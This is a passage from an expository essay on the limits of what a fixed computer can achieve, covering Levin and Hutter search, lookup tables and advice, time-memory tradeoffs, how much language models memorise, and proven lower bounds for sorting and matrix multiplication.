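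The method works for problems whose answers are easy to check. Finding the prime factors of a large number may take a long time, for example, but anyone can check a proposed answer by multiplying the factors. Levin's search runs all possible programs in parallel. It gives a program of l bits a fraction 2^(−l) of the processor's time, so each extra bit halves a program's share. The search checks whatever the programs print and stops at the first correct answer. If some program of l bits would find and check an answer in t steps, the search takes at most about 2^l × t steps.

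One processor can run an endless list of programs by taking turns. In a simple version by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi, the order is 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4 and so on. Program 1 gets every second step, program 2 gets every fourth, and program k gets one step in every 2^k.

The cost rises very quickly with the length of the best program:

| Length of best program | Maximum slowdown | Search time if the best program takes 1 second |
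|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1,024 | 17 minutes |
| 20 bits | about 10^6 | 12 days |
| 50 bits | about 10^15 | 36 million years |
| 1,000 bits | about 10^301 | about 10^293 years |

A thousand bits is only 125 bytes, enough for a line or two of text. The figures in the table are maximums, because a shorter program may find an answer first even if it is slower. One very short program tries every possible answer in order. If the answer is 40 bits long, this program needs at most about 10^12 attempts, and it will succeed long before a clever 1,000-bit program has executed its first instruction.

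The slowdown also depends on the programming language, because a clever program can be short if the language has short names for useful routines. In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) credit Ray Solomonoff with observing that experience can shorten programs in this way, even for tasks that are new to the solver. They prove that the logarithm of the maximum speed-up from training data equals the amount of information the data share with the solution, so each shared bit can halve the search time. If experience reduced a program's description from 1,000 bits to 30, the maximum slowdown would fall from 10^301 to about a billion. Storing this knowledge takes up memory on the fixed computer, and acquiring it uses some of the search budget.

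Levin doubts that the slowdown has to be enormous. He argues that human brains evolved for jumping around in trees, yet people have proved Fermat's Last Theorem, so brains must have some efficient and fairly universal way of guessing. He wonders whether the brain has a language that wastes very few bits, but adds that this is "just a feeling". No one knows whether every algorithm for a sufficiently general search problem can be beaten tenfold on infinitely many inputs.

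### Hutter's search through proofs

Levin's search doesn't help a chess program, because there is no quick way to check whether a move is the best one. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes an algorithm that searches for proofs about programs, so it doesn't need to check answers. The algorithm starts from an exact specification of the problem, such as a slow program that solves it, and runs three processes in parallel.

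1. The first process gets 10 per cent of the time and goes through all possible proofs in a fixed system of logic, in order of length. Some of them prove that a program p always gives the same answers as the original and never exceeds a certain time limit, t_p. The process adds each such program and its time limit to a list.
2. The second process also gets 10 per cent. It calculates the time limits for the current input, x, and keeps track of the program with the lowest.
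3. The third process gets the remaining 80 per cent. It runs the program with the lowest time limit for 1 step, then starts again with 2 steps, 4, 8 and so on, until a program finishes. If a better program has turned up, it switches to that one when it restarts.

For every program p that has the required proof, the total time is at most

5 × t_p(x) + d_p × (the time needed to calculate t_p(x)) + c_p

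The number 5 comes from the third process. Restarting with a doubled allowance can multiply the running time by up to 4, and having only 80 per cent of the processor increases this to 5. Levin's search gives a good program a tiny share of the time throughout, whereas Hutter's algorithm gives it 80 per cent once the first two processes have found it and calculated its time limit. The time needed to find its proof, c_p, is therefore added to the total only once and is the same for every input. A machine that has to solve many inputs can keep the list and do this search only once.

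Hutter's example is matrix multiplication. The standard method for two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ steps, and Strassen's takes a constant times n^2.81. Nobody knows whether any method takes only a constant times n² log n. If one exists, and there is a proof that it is correct and runs that fast, Hutter's algorithm will match it to within a factor of 5 on large enough matrices, even if no mathematician ever discovers it.

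The added terms are enormous. If the shortest proof is L bits long, c_p is 40 × 2^(L+1) times a multiple of L². The last line of the proof has to contain the program, so a 1,000-bit program will normally need a proof longer than 1,000 bits. Even a 1,000-bit proof would make c_p about 10^309 steps, which is more than Levin's slowdown for the same program. The other constant, d_p, is 40 × 2^(length of p + length of the program that calculates its time limit), so it exceeds 10^301 for a 1,000-bit program. Hutter calls his bounds "tremendous" and warns that the usual notation for growth rates hides such numbers, because it doesn't distinguish 10^42 from 1.

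The factor of 5 therefore has little effect on the total until 5 × t_p(x) exceeds the other terms. With c_p at 10^309, that happens only when the best program needs more than 10^308 steps, and no machine will ever complete that many.

Hutter's algorithm also ignores every program that lacks a proof, which is how it avoids Blum's theorem. If every program in one of Blum's endless chains had a proof, going through the proofs would produce the kind of list that Blum showed to be impossible. Some programs, including many methods for finding the shortest route through a set of cities, have a proof that they give the right answer but no good limit on their running time. For these, Hutter's algorithm can use the program's actual running time as the limit, but the multiplying factor then becomes 5 + d_p, which is as bad as Levin's.

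Hutter says that his theorem "does not help at all" with poorly specified problems. Translation from Russian is one such problem, since nobody has formally defined a good translation, and the neural networks that translate well have no proofs of correctness. Hutter's own algorithm would not qualify for its list of provably correct algorithms either. A proof that it always gives the right answer, written in the system of logic it searches, would also prove that system consistent, and Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

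### An answer within an hour

Computer scientists call an algorithm "optimal up to a constant" if no other algorithm beats it by more than some fixed factor, however large the input. Levin's search is optimal in this sense for problems with checkable answers. Hutter's algorithm is too, on large enough inputs, when compared with programs that have the required proofs. Whether such an algorithm can meet a deadline depends on the size of the constant.

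Suppose a V100, running at about 10^14 operations per second, has to answer within an hour. Even if every operation counts as one step of a program, it has only 3.6 × 10^17 steps. Levin's search gives a 58-bit program one step in every 2.9 × 10^17, so that program executes a single instruction before time runs out, and longer programs don't start. Fifty-eight bits is about seven characters. A processor a million times faster would extend the limit by only 20 bits.

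Hutter's algorithm does better, but only because it already has a program to run. In an hour, its first process could not check all proofs of even 60 bits, and proofs that short can't establish anything useful about a program. The third process would spend the whole hour on the original program, so the result would be the same as running that program directly, but could take up to five times as long. If the original needed 20 minutes, Hutter's algorithm might need 100 and miss the deadline, which would score zero under a rule that gives no credit for late answers.

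Hutter also proves that one program is nearly as short as the shortest one with a proof and is also the fastest, up to the factor of 5 and the added terms. He concludes that longer programs can save "at most a finite number of computation steps". On a machine limited to an hour, a finite saving could determine whether it produces a good answer or none. Hutter asks whether the search for asymptotically fastest programs tends to produce fast or slow ones for inputs of practical size. His examples suggest slow ones, though he adds that this may only reflect people's inability to do better.

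If a program is proved optimal up to a constant factor k, its score on a machine k times as fast is an upper limit on the ceiling, as with Russell and Subramanian's asymptotic definition. For Levin's search on a computer with 8 megabytes of program memory, competing programs can be up to 2^26 bits long, so k is about 2^(2^26). Measuring this limit would require a computer faster than the original by a factor with 20 million digits.

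## May the programmer store the answers in advance?

The ceiling counts only the resources a program uses while it runs. A programmer may therefore spend a century preparing the program and store the results in the machine's memory. In the extreme case, the program is a lookup table, and the machine only has to find the right entry.

Suppose a test consists of 10,000 yes-or-no questions and the programmer has seen them. The answers take up 1,250 bytes. The program also needs a short fingerprint of each question so that it can recognise them in any order. At 8 bytes per fingerprint, the whole table takes up about 80 kilobytes, or one per cent of the memory of the 8-megabyte chess computer. Any machine with that much room would get full marks, whether the questions were about spelling or quantum chemistry. Its best possible score on this test would depend on its memory and on what the programmer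 knew, and hardly at all on its speed.

Carlsmith faced the same problem when he asked how many FLOP/s are enough to do what a brain does, because with a large enough lookup table the answer would be close to none. He therefore assumes that memory and other resources are adequate for the FLOP/s in question, but not in "unrealistically extreme abundance". In an endnote, he gives the example of the memory that a giant lookup table would need. He adds that trades between FLOP/s and other resources might cause complications even in less extreme cases.

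His assumption suits a question in which memory can vary. On a fixed computer the memory is given, and a table that fits in it is a program like any other. A buyer who wants correct answers has little reason to care whether the machine works them out or looks them up, having paid for the memory as well as the processor. The only objection to tables is that they may make the ceiling uninformative, and whether they do depends on how much they can cover.

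### What fits into 8 megabytes

Eight megabytes is 2²⁶ bits. If every question is 25 bits long and has a yes-or-no answer, there are 2²⁵ possible questions, about 34 million. Each question can serve as the address of its answer, so the table needs one bit per question and no fingerprints. It takes up 4 megabytes, half the memory. A table for 26-bit questions would leave no room for the program that reads it, and one for 27-bit questions would need twice the memory. A question typed in 60 characters has 480 bits, and a table for every possible question of that length would need more than 10¹⁴⁴ entries, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

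A cleverer program can avoid storing a full table for at most a tiny fraction of the yes-or-no functions on 27-bit questions. There are 2²⁷ questions, each with two possible answers, so there are 2^(2²⁷) such functions. The memory can hold at most 2^(2²⁶) different programs, and each program computes at most one function. The machine can therefore compute at most one in every 2^(2²⁶) of these functions.

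Counting also limits how many answers a program can get right. Suppose a coin toss settles the answer to each of the 2²⁷ questions. A program could store about half the answers and guess the rest, for an average score of about 75 per cent. About 2^(2²⁶) functions agree with any one program on at least 89 per cent of the questions. There are at most 2^(2²⁶) programs, so together they could come that close to at most 2^(2²⁶) × 2^(2²⁶) = 2^(2²⁷) functions, which is just enough to include every possible function. At any smaller error rate, they would miss nearly all of them. So for almost every such function, the best possible score on this machine lies between about 75 and 89 per cent.

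This limit is exact enough to be useful, and its proof doesn't depend on how the programs work or on the processor. For tasks without any pattern, only memory matters. A processor a million times faster would face the same limit, but a little over 8 megabytes of extra memory would remove it.

People don't choose tasks at random, and useful tasks usually do have a pattern. Deciding whether a 27-bit number is prime is one of the 2^(2²⁷) functions, and the full table of answers would not fit. But a program of a few hundred bytes can test the number by dividing it by 2 and by every odd number up to 11,585, which takes at most about 5,800 divisions. The counting argument doesn't identify any particular function that is out of reach, so we can't use it to tell whether good chess or good translation needs more than 8 megabytes.

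### Trading memory for time

A programmer can also store part of the work and leave the rest for the machine. The cryptographer Martin Hellman published a method of this kind in 1980. Suppose a cipher has 10¹² possible keys, and an attacker has seen a standard message encrypted with an unknown key. Encrypting is quick, but no one knows how to work backwards to the key. The attacker could try every key, which takes up to 10¹² encryptions, or encrypt the standard message with every key beforehand and store the 10¹² results.

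Hellman's preparation needs much less storage:

1. Pick a starting key, encrypt the standard message with it, and turn the result into another key by a fixed rule.
2. Repeat this 10,000 times to make a chain, and store only the first and last keys.
3. Make 10,000 chains for one table, and 10,000 tables altogether. Each table uses a different rule for turning results into keys, because too many chains under one rule would run into each other and cover the same keys again.

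To find an unknown key, the attacker turns the encrypted message into a key and continues the chain until it reaches a stored end. The attacker then recomputes that chain from its start up to the key that produced the message. Searching each table takes about 10,000 steps, so the whole search takes about 10⁸, and the stored chains also number 10⁸. Some keys are missing from the tables because chains still overlap.

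In general, if N is the number of keys, M the number of stored chains and T the number of steps, then M² × T = N². Halving the memory makes the search four times as long. The preparation takes about N steps in every case. At a million encryptions a second, the preparation would take 12 days, and finding a key afterwards would take under two minutes. Without the tables, the same machine could try only about one key in 8,000 in two minutes.

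Chess programmers have done this on a much larger scale. An endgame table lists the result of perfect play for every position with certain pieces on the board, and programs build it by working backwards from the final positions. In *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, revoof announced on the chess site Lichess that two programmers had finished the first free set for up to seven pieces, counting the kings. A machine with these tables never gives away a won or drawn position in such an endgame, and no program can do better, so its upper bound there is known.

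The tables grow very quickly with the number of pieces, and a game of chess starts with 32. A public collection in an older format, *nalimov tablebases*, takes about 7 gigabytes for up to five pieces and 1.15 terabytes for up to six, about 160 times as much. Ronald de Man, who posts as syzygy, estimates in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator* (2026) that a full set for eight pieces would take between 1,500 and 2,000 terabytes. It would consist of 2,520 endgames, the largest taking about 5 terabytes each. In *Tablebase suggestion* (2026), he cites Kirill Kryukov's count of 87 trillion legal positions for a single eight-piece endgame.

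De Man's new program had completed two of the eight-piece endgames by the end of May 2026. One of them, four knights against two rooks, took 5 hours and 40 minutes on a desktop computer with 256 gigabytes of memory. Because the four knights are interchangeable, as are the two rooks, this endgame is 48 times smaller than it would be if those six pieces were all different. He estimates that the largest endgames without pawns might take about 12 days each, and those with one pawn about a month. De Man thinks the computation is nearly manageable, but doubts that anyone wants to host the files.

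His figures also show how much pattern there is in a useful task. The endgame with four knights has about 567 billion positions, each a win, a draw or a loss. If the three results were equally common and followed no pattern, each position would need 1.58 bits. The file of results takes 20.4 gigabytes, or about 0.29 bits per position. Part of the saving is possible because nearly three quarters of the positions are draws, and the rest comes from other regularities the compression can use. But compression makes the results slower to retrieve. Gomboc, Shelton and colleagues found in *Comparing Lossless Compression Methods for Chess Endgame Data* (2024) that this format, Syzygy, was the most compact of those they compared and the slowest to query.

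Complexity theorists call stored information of this sort "advice". A program with advice receives an extra string of bits that may depend only on the question's length. The string can contain anything, including facts that no program could work out. For example, if we number all possible programs, we can write the question of whether program n ever stops as a row of n ones. Alan Turing proved that no program can answer this question for every n. A program with advice can, using one bit for each length, because there is only one question of each length.

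At the other extreme, 2ⁿ bits of advice are enough for a full lookup table for yes-or-no questions of n bits. In 1980, Richard Karp and Richard Lipton studied amounts in between, which grow no faster than some fixed power of n. They showed that if this much advice could make every problem with quickly checkable answers quick to solve, an infinite hierarchy of apparently harder problems would collapse to its second level. Few theorists expect that collapse, so some useful tasks probably stay hard even with the best advice of this size, at least when the questions are long enough. The theorem doesn't limit what a fixed computer can do, because such a computer can read only questions of limited length.

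### How much a trained model stores

A trained neural network also stores the results of earlier computation in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Some of what the parameters hold, such as the capitals of countries, is close to a lookup table. But a language model can also add two numbers whose sum it has never seen, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model had stored it.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) removed this ambiguity in *How much do language models memorize?* by training models on random strings. They drew each symbol independently and with equal probability, so there was no pattern to learn, and any information a model held about a particular string had to be memorised. They measured this information as the number of bits saved by using the model to compress the data. The savings grew with the size of the data set and then levelled off, and they took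 the highest value as the model's capacity.

The tabulated models had between 80,000 and 6.9 million parameters and the same general design as GPT models. They stored an average of 3.51 bits per parameter when each parameter took up 16 bits of memory, and only 3.83 when each took up 32. An ordinary file of the same size could hold more than four times as much as the 16-bit models and more than eight times as much as the 32-bit ones. But the experiment measured only what the models stored through training, and a better way of setting the parameters might store more. These figures are therefore lower limits on the most that a network of a given size can store.

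Other experiments give different numbers. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used invented facts and found about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when the model met each fact 1,000 times in training. Reducing each parameter to 8 bits of memory did not lower this capacity, but reducing it to 4 bits cut the capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the method of Morris and colleagues with random labels in 96 training runs and found about 0.78 bits per parameter. The result evidently depends on what the model has to store and how it is trained. The number of repetitions matters too. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

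Even at the highest of these figures, a large language model could not store all its training text as a table. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters and about 7 terabytes of training data. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store 3.6 gigabytes, or roughly one two-thousandth of the data. When they trained models on real text, the models memorised individual passages until their capacity was full, then began to learn patterns that applied more widely. But 3.6 gigabytes is enough for the questions and answers of more than 40,000 tests like the one with 10,000 questions, so a model that relies mostly on general patterns could still have memorised a particular test.

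Designers can also increase what a model stores without a matching increase in computation. A "mixture of experts" network has many parts, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each input. Allen-Zhu and Li found that such a network with 32 experts used 8.8 per cent of its parameters at a time, yet its capacity was only 1.3 times lower than that of an ordinary network with the same total number of parameters. This design also trades memory for time, and would most benefit a machine with plenty of memory and a slow processor.

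### Asking questions the programmer has not seen

Suppose a test draws yes-or-no questions at random from all 2⁴⁰ possible 40-bit questions after the program is finished, so the programmer can't know which answers to store. An 8-megabyte table can hold answers to at most 67 million of the 1.1 trillion possible questions, or 0.006 per cent. A program that looks up the stored answers and guesses the rest would score 50.003 per cent. If another program scores 90 per cent, it must be using some pattern in the answers.

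But keeping the questions secret does not by itself lower the ceiling, because the ceiling is a maximum over all possible programs, including those nobody would think of writing. Once somebody has drawn 10,000 questions, one of these programs happens to contain the right answers. To exclude it, the definition must average each program's score over all the tests that might come up, and then choose the highest average. Russell and Subramanian's definition already does this when the designer is unsure which environment the program will face.

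Somebody still has to decide how likely each question is, and real questions are not spread evenly. If half of all questions came from a list of 10 million common ones, a small table of answers to that list would get half the questions right, and guessing the rest would raise its score to 75 per cent. It is hard to call this cheating, since doctors also remember the common diseases. When the programmer has not seen the questions in advance, stored answers count in proportion to how often people need them. This seems right for a machine in everyday use, though it does not measure the processor's contribution separately.

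In practice, it is also hard to know what data a program has been given. Language models learn from huge collections of text, which may include the test. One way to check is to look for signs in a model's behaviour that a passage was in its training data. Morris and colleagues predict from their measurements that most modern models have trained on too much data for this check to work reliably on an average passage.

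### Limiting the length of the program

A 1,000-bit program is too short to store 10,000 answers. If coin tosses had determined the answers, almost certainly no program that short could get more than about 68 per cent of them right. The calculation is the same as for the 8-megabyte machine. So if a 1,000-bit program scores 90 per cent, the answers almost certainly follow a pattern, even if the programmer saw the questions in advance. Keeping the questions secret gives no such assurance once they leak.

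Unfortunately, useful knowledge also takes up space, so a limit on program length that rules out stored answers can rule out useful knowledge too. A list of 50,000 Russian words with their English equivalents, at 10 bytes an entry, takes 4 million bits. A limit of 1,000 bits would exclude every competent translator, while a limit that allowed the word list would leave room for the answer sheet to the 10,000-question test, which needs about 650,000 bits. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, just as Legg and Hutter's weights depend on the choice of reference machine. Any limit well below the machine's memory can also set the ceiling lower than what the machine can really do.

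### Charging for the preparation

The definition could instead charge the program for the computation that went into making it:

cost per answer = cost of running the program once + cost of preparation ÷ number of answers

When preparation is counted, Hellman's tables are useless to an attacker who wants only one key, because preparing them takes as many steps as trying every key. For 10,000 keys, the preparation comes to 10⁸ steps per key, and the total of about 2 × 10⁸ steps per key is 5,000 times smaller than a full search. Training the image classifier ResNet-152 took a billion times as much computation as classifying one picture, so after a billion pictures, training makes up half of the computation per picture. A table made for a single test loses all its advantage, because the count includes the computation used to work out each stored answer.

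Deciding what preparation to count is difficult. Carlsmith describes training as turning computation, data and other resources into "software you wouldn't otherwise know how to make". Of these, computation is the easiest to count. A table of the melting points of metals takes almost no computation to prepare, but somebody had to melt the metals, and there is no agreed way to convert furnace time into FLOP. Strassen's fast method for multiplying matrices came from a mathematician's thinking, which is just as hard to convert. If the total leaves out such work, a programmer can keep it low by having people do the preparation.

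The number of answers causes a different problem, because nobody knows it when the program is written and it has nothing to do with the hardware. If a thousand times as many people used the same program, the average work per answer would fall, and the program would appear to make better use of the same machine.

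## For which tasks is the limit known?

Knowing a machine's limit on a task requires a good program and a proof that no program can do much better. Such a proof, called a lower bound, shows that every algorithm for the task needs at least a certain amount of time or memory. Sorting a list is the standard example, because the best programs come very close to the proven minimum.

### Sorting a million items

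Suppose a program sorts a list and can learn about the items only by comparing them two at a time. Three items can be in six orders. Each comparison has two possible results, so two comparisons give at most four patterns, which is too few to tell six orders apart. Any such program therefore needs a third comparison in some cases.

The same reasoning works for longer lists. There are n! possible orders of n items, where n! means n × (n−1) × … × 1, and k comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k of them. In the worst case, a program needs at least

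log₂(n!) comparisons

Liu (2021) explains in *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds* that the minimum number of comparisons needed to sort n items grows in proportion to n log n. For a million items, it is about 18.49 million.

Merge sort, a standard textbook method, splits the list in half, sorts each half in the same way and merges the results. To merge two sorted lists, it repeatedly compares the two front items and takes the smaller, so merging m items in total takes at most m − 1 comparisons. For a million items, the last merge takes at most 999,999 comparisons, the two before it at most 999,998 together, the four before those 999,996, and so on for 20 rounds. The total is at most 18,951,425 comparisons, 2.5 per cent above the minimum. If a machine made a billion comparisons a second and spent no time on anything else, its best possible worst-case time for sorting the list would be between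 18.5 and 19 milliseconds.

But a real computer can do more with numbers than compare them. To sort a million people by age, a program can keep one counter for each age, go through the list once to fill the counters, and then write out each age as many times as it occurred, without ever comparing two people. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) puts this method, called counting sort, at 4n steps, or 4 million for a list of a million. These steps are not quite equivalent to the comparisons counted for comparison sorting, but the work grows in proportion to n instead of n log n. Counting sort also needs enough memory for one counter per possible value, which means little more than a hundred counters for ages but 2⁶⁴ for arbitrary 64-bit numbers.

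The bound of 18.49 million therefore applies only to programs that work by comparison, and a fixed computer can also run others. All of them must still look at every item, which takes at least n steps. This limit is much weaker, but it applies to any machine that reads one item at a time.

### Multiplying matrices

Nobody knows the limit for multiplying two matrices, which accounts for most of the arithmetic in a neural network. The school method for two n × n matrices takes about n³ multiplications. Any program needs at least about n² steps, because it has to write each of the n² entries in the answer. Mathematicians call the necessary power of n the exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, and define it as the limit that the best possible methods approach as n grows.

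Strassen's method, from 1969, multiplies 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications where the school method uses eight. A large matrix can be treated as a 2 × 2 arrangement of smaller blocks, so the method can be applied recursively to the blocks. If a method of this type multiplies n × n matrices with r multiplications, then ω is at most log r ÷ log n. For Strassen's method, this bound is log 7 ÷ log 2, or about 2.81.

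Later researchers brought the figure down to 2.371339 by 2025, mostly by refining a technique called the laser method. In August 2026, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues lowered it to 2.371177 in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*. They recast the optimisation problem at the centre of the laser method, designed a new algorithm to solve it, and then refined that algorithm with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to improve programs.

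That record lasted about two months. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25, as part of a large release of mathematics written by AI. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) soon gave its own version of the proof, which also covers number systems that OpenAI's did not. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) reached the same bound with a different main tool.

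| Exponent | Origin | Steps for n = 10,000, ignoring constant factors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | School method | 10¹² |
| 2.81 | Strassen, 1969 | 1.7 × 10¹¹ |
| 2.371339 | Laser method, 2025 | 3.06 × 10⁹ |
| 2.371177 | Dupont and colleagues, 2026 | 3.05 × 10⁹ |
| 2.25 | OpenAI, 2026 | 10⁹ |
| 2 | Proven minimum | 10⁸ |

The new proof starts from polynomials because multiplying two of them takes few multiplications of numbers. The school method takes 10,000 multiplications for two polynomials with 100 coefficients each. But their product has only 199 coefficients, and its values at 199 points determine all of them. A program can evaluate both polynomials at those points and multiply the values in pairs. The theory counts only these 199 multiplications, which are the only ones that involve both polynomials. Multiplying a polynomial by a single number is also the simplest kind of matrix multiplication,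 a number times a row of numbers. The proof uses this overlap to pack many small matrix products into a few polynomial products, and then separates the matrix products again.

Amanov and colleagues also prove that no combination of the proof's current ingredients can bring the exponent below 9/4. That limit applies only to this approach, and the proven lower bound for matrix multiplication itself is still 2. For some rectangular matrices, however, they settle the exponent. Multiplying an n² × n matrix by an n × n² matrix gives an answer with n⁴ entries, so any method needs at least n⁴ steps, and theirs takes only slightly more when n is large.

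None of this has yet produced a faster program on a real computer. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), which examines OpenAI's release, describes the proof as non-constructive and finds "no competitive finite matrix size" in it. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) has since given an explicit algorithm with the same exponent, but an exponent leaves out constant factors, which can be enormous. Sherry and Thompson knew of no implementation of the 1990 Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm or its successors, whose constant factors make them impractical. On a machine whose memory limits the matrix size, an algorithm with a worse exponent can easily be faster.

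### Why proofs of a minimum are rare

A proof that a task needs a minimum number of steps has to rule out every faster program, including those that work in ways nobody has thought of. Chapman describes such proofs as "elusive and relatively poorly understood" in *A Dual Perspective on Computational Complexity*. The sorting bound was easy to prove because it covers only programs that gain information by comparing items.

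According to the time hierarchy theorem, for every ordinary time limit t there is a problem that no program can solve within t steps on all inputs, but that some program can solve in slightly more. The problem is constructed for the proof, as Hartmanis and Hopcroft constructed their function without a fastest program. Given the text of a program p, the task is to run p on its own text for t steps, answer "no" if p has answered "yes", and answer "yes" in every other case. If some program q could always do this within t steps, then q, given its own text, would have to give the opposite of the answer it gives, which is impossible. A program allowed slightly more than t steps can solve the problem by running p and reversing the result.

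*The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch et al., 2026) applies the time hierarchy theorem to neural networks. A network of a given size performs a fixed number of calculations for each answer, or a multiple of that number if it writes out its reasoning. It therefore cannot exactly solve problems that require more calculations, and has to approximate the answers. Like Blum's theorem, however, this theorem concerns inputs of unlimited length, and the problem used to prove it, about programs that contradict themselves, has no practical use.

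For problems that people do need to solve, the main question is whether P equals NP. P is the class of problems that some program can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of problems for which a program can check a proposed solution that quickly. A salesman who wants a round trip of less than 5,000 kilometres through 100 cities can check any suggested route by adding up the distances, so his problem is in NP. Every known exact method for finding such a route takes time that grows exponentially with the number of cities in the worst case. If P does not equal NP, no future method can keep the worst-case time within a fixed power of n. Most computer scientists expect that P does not equal NP, but nobody has proved it.

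Even a proof that planning trips becomes infeasible with enough cities would not give a numerical limit for a particular computer, because if the computer only plans trips through 100 cities, its problems might never be that large.

Theorists believe much more about the limits of algorithms than they can prove. In one game, two players take turns setting the variables of a logical formula to true or false, and the first player wins if the formula comes out true. Deciding who wins with perfect play is at least as hard as any problem in NP, and theorists expect the time it takes to grow exponentially with the formula's length. But *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (Williams, 2025) lists proving that the time must grow even slightly faster than the formula's length as an open problem.

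### What a small memory can do

Williams's own result concerns memory. A program that runs for t steps can use at most about t memory cells, since it needs a step to write in each one. In 1975 Hopcroft, Paul and Valiant showed that another program could always do the same job with about t ÷ log t cells. For decades theorists commonly believed that nobody could do much better. Williams proved that about √(t log t) cells are enough. Ignoring constant factors, a computation of 10¹² steps can be done with about 25 billion cells by the 1975 theorem and about 6 million by Williams's.

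His method saves memory by recomputing things instead of storing them.

1. Divide the computation into blocks of b steps. In b steps, a program can change only a small stretch of memory, so the result of a block depends on the results of only a few earlier blocks.
2. Draw these dependencies as a tree, with the final result at the root and the input at the leaves.
3. Work out the value at the root with an algorithm that James Cook and Ian Mertz published in 2024. The obvious method stores intermediate results at every level of the tree, while theirs uses the same memory over and over for different levels.
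4. Choose b to balance the memory needed for a single block against the memory needed to keep track of a position in the tree. The best choice is about √(t log t).

The new program takes much longer to run because the work at a single point in the tree grows exponentially with b. In the example, b is about 6 million, so no computer could finish. The program is therefore useless on a fixed computer with a deadline, but it shows that a small memory does not by itself make long computations impossible.

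The theorem applies to multitape Turing machines, idealised computers that move along their memory one cell at a time. Real processors can jump to any address, and Williams can extend the theorem to such processors only for programs whose sequence of memory accesses is easy to work out in advance.

The same theorem also gives a new lower bound on running time. Some problems are known to need s cells of memory. If a program could solve one of them in much less than s² steps, Williams's method would turn it into a program that used fewer than s cells, a contradiction. These problems therefore take nearly s² steps on a multitape machine. Earlier proofs for general machines gave only about s log s. For a problem that needs a million cells, the proven minimum rises from about 20 million steps to nearly 10¹², again ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

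Expert opinion about what is impossible may depend on the order of discoveries. Williams says it was fortunate that Cook and Mertz found their algorithm before he found the link between running time and trees. If he had found the link first, he thinks, researchers including himself would probably have taken it as a sign that no such algorithm could exist, and might have discouraged others from looking for one.

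### How many algorithms are already the best possible?

Sorting and matrix multiplication could be unusual. To get a broader picture, Sherry and Thompson collected algorithms from 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers and grouped them into 113 families by the problem they solve. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement if it had a lower worst-case running time for large inputs.

Progress was very uneven. About half the families had improved little or not at all since their first algorithm, while 14 per cent had improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year on average, typically because somebody replaced an exponential method with one that took a fixed power of n steps. One textbook problem is to find the stretch of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. In 1977 the only method took n³ steps. By 1982 researchers had reduced this to n², then n log n, and finally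 n. For a list of a million numbers, the work fell from about 10¹⁸ steps to about 10⁶ in five years, and it can't fall much further because a program has to read the list.

The rate of improvement also depends on how much data there is:

| Size of problem | Median improvement a year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

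Sherry and Thompson suggested that some families had not improved because their algorithms were already optimal, but did not count them. Liu counted them by looking up the best lower bound on the computation required for each of the 113 families. The best algorithm matched the bound in 64 per cent of families, and the gap was small in another 15 per cent. Only four families had room for an exponential improvement. Li and colleagues, from the same research group, give the share of optimal families as "around half".

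Lower bounds are often hard to prove, but many are easy, which partly explains why both figures are so high. Rome, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?*, found that 39 per cent of families have an algorithm whose running time grows no faster than the length of the input. A program that has to read all its input can't do better than that. Other bounds depend on conjectures. Since 1968, programmers have had a method that takes about n² steps to find the smallest number of single-letter changes that turn one string of n letters into another, such as HUMPTY into DUMPTY. In 2015 two teams proved that no method can be substantially faster if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. This hypothesis is an unproven assumption, stronger than P ≠ NP, about how slowly any program must solve certain logical formulas. Liu counts the n² method as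 optimal because most computer scientists accept the hypothesis.

"Optimal" here also means optimal only up to a constant factor, so better algorithms may still improve performance on a fixed computer, even in a family that theorists regard as finished.

The best algorithm can also depend on the machine. Rome and colleagues extended the list to 118 families and found that in 17 per cent of them the fastest algorithm was not the one that used the least memory. In the other families, one algorithm is at least as good as its rivals in both speed and memory use.

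### Predicting text

All these surveys leave out tasks such as translation or conversation, which have no exact definition of a right answer. But one open-ended task, predicting the next piece of a text, does have a limit on the score, because researchers can measure how well a program does it.

The limit on predicting text is its entropy, the average uncertainty, in bits, that remains about the next symbol for a perfect predictor given all the previous ones. If every tenth symbol in a file records the toss of a fair coin and a simple rule determines the rest, the entropy is one bit for every ten symbols, and no program can do better on average, however fast the computer. Ordinary writing also has some entropy, since a sentence can usually continue in several ways.

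Entropy limits the score but doesn't determine how much computation is needed to reach it, because the perfect predictor has unlimited time. Suppose a file contains a long English passage encrypted with one of 10¹² possible keys. After reading the first few lines, the perfect predictor tries every key, finds the one that produces English, and predicts the rest of the passage as well as if it were in plain text. A machine with time for only a thousand encryptions will almost certainly miss the key and predict the passage no better than random noise. The best score this machine can expect is far below the limit set by entropy, and the gap depends on how fast anyone can break the cipher.

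The "irreducible term" in a scaling law is an attempt to estimate a similar limit from experiments. A scaling law is a formula fitted to the results of training many models of different sizes. A common form is

error = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

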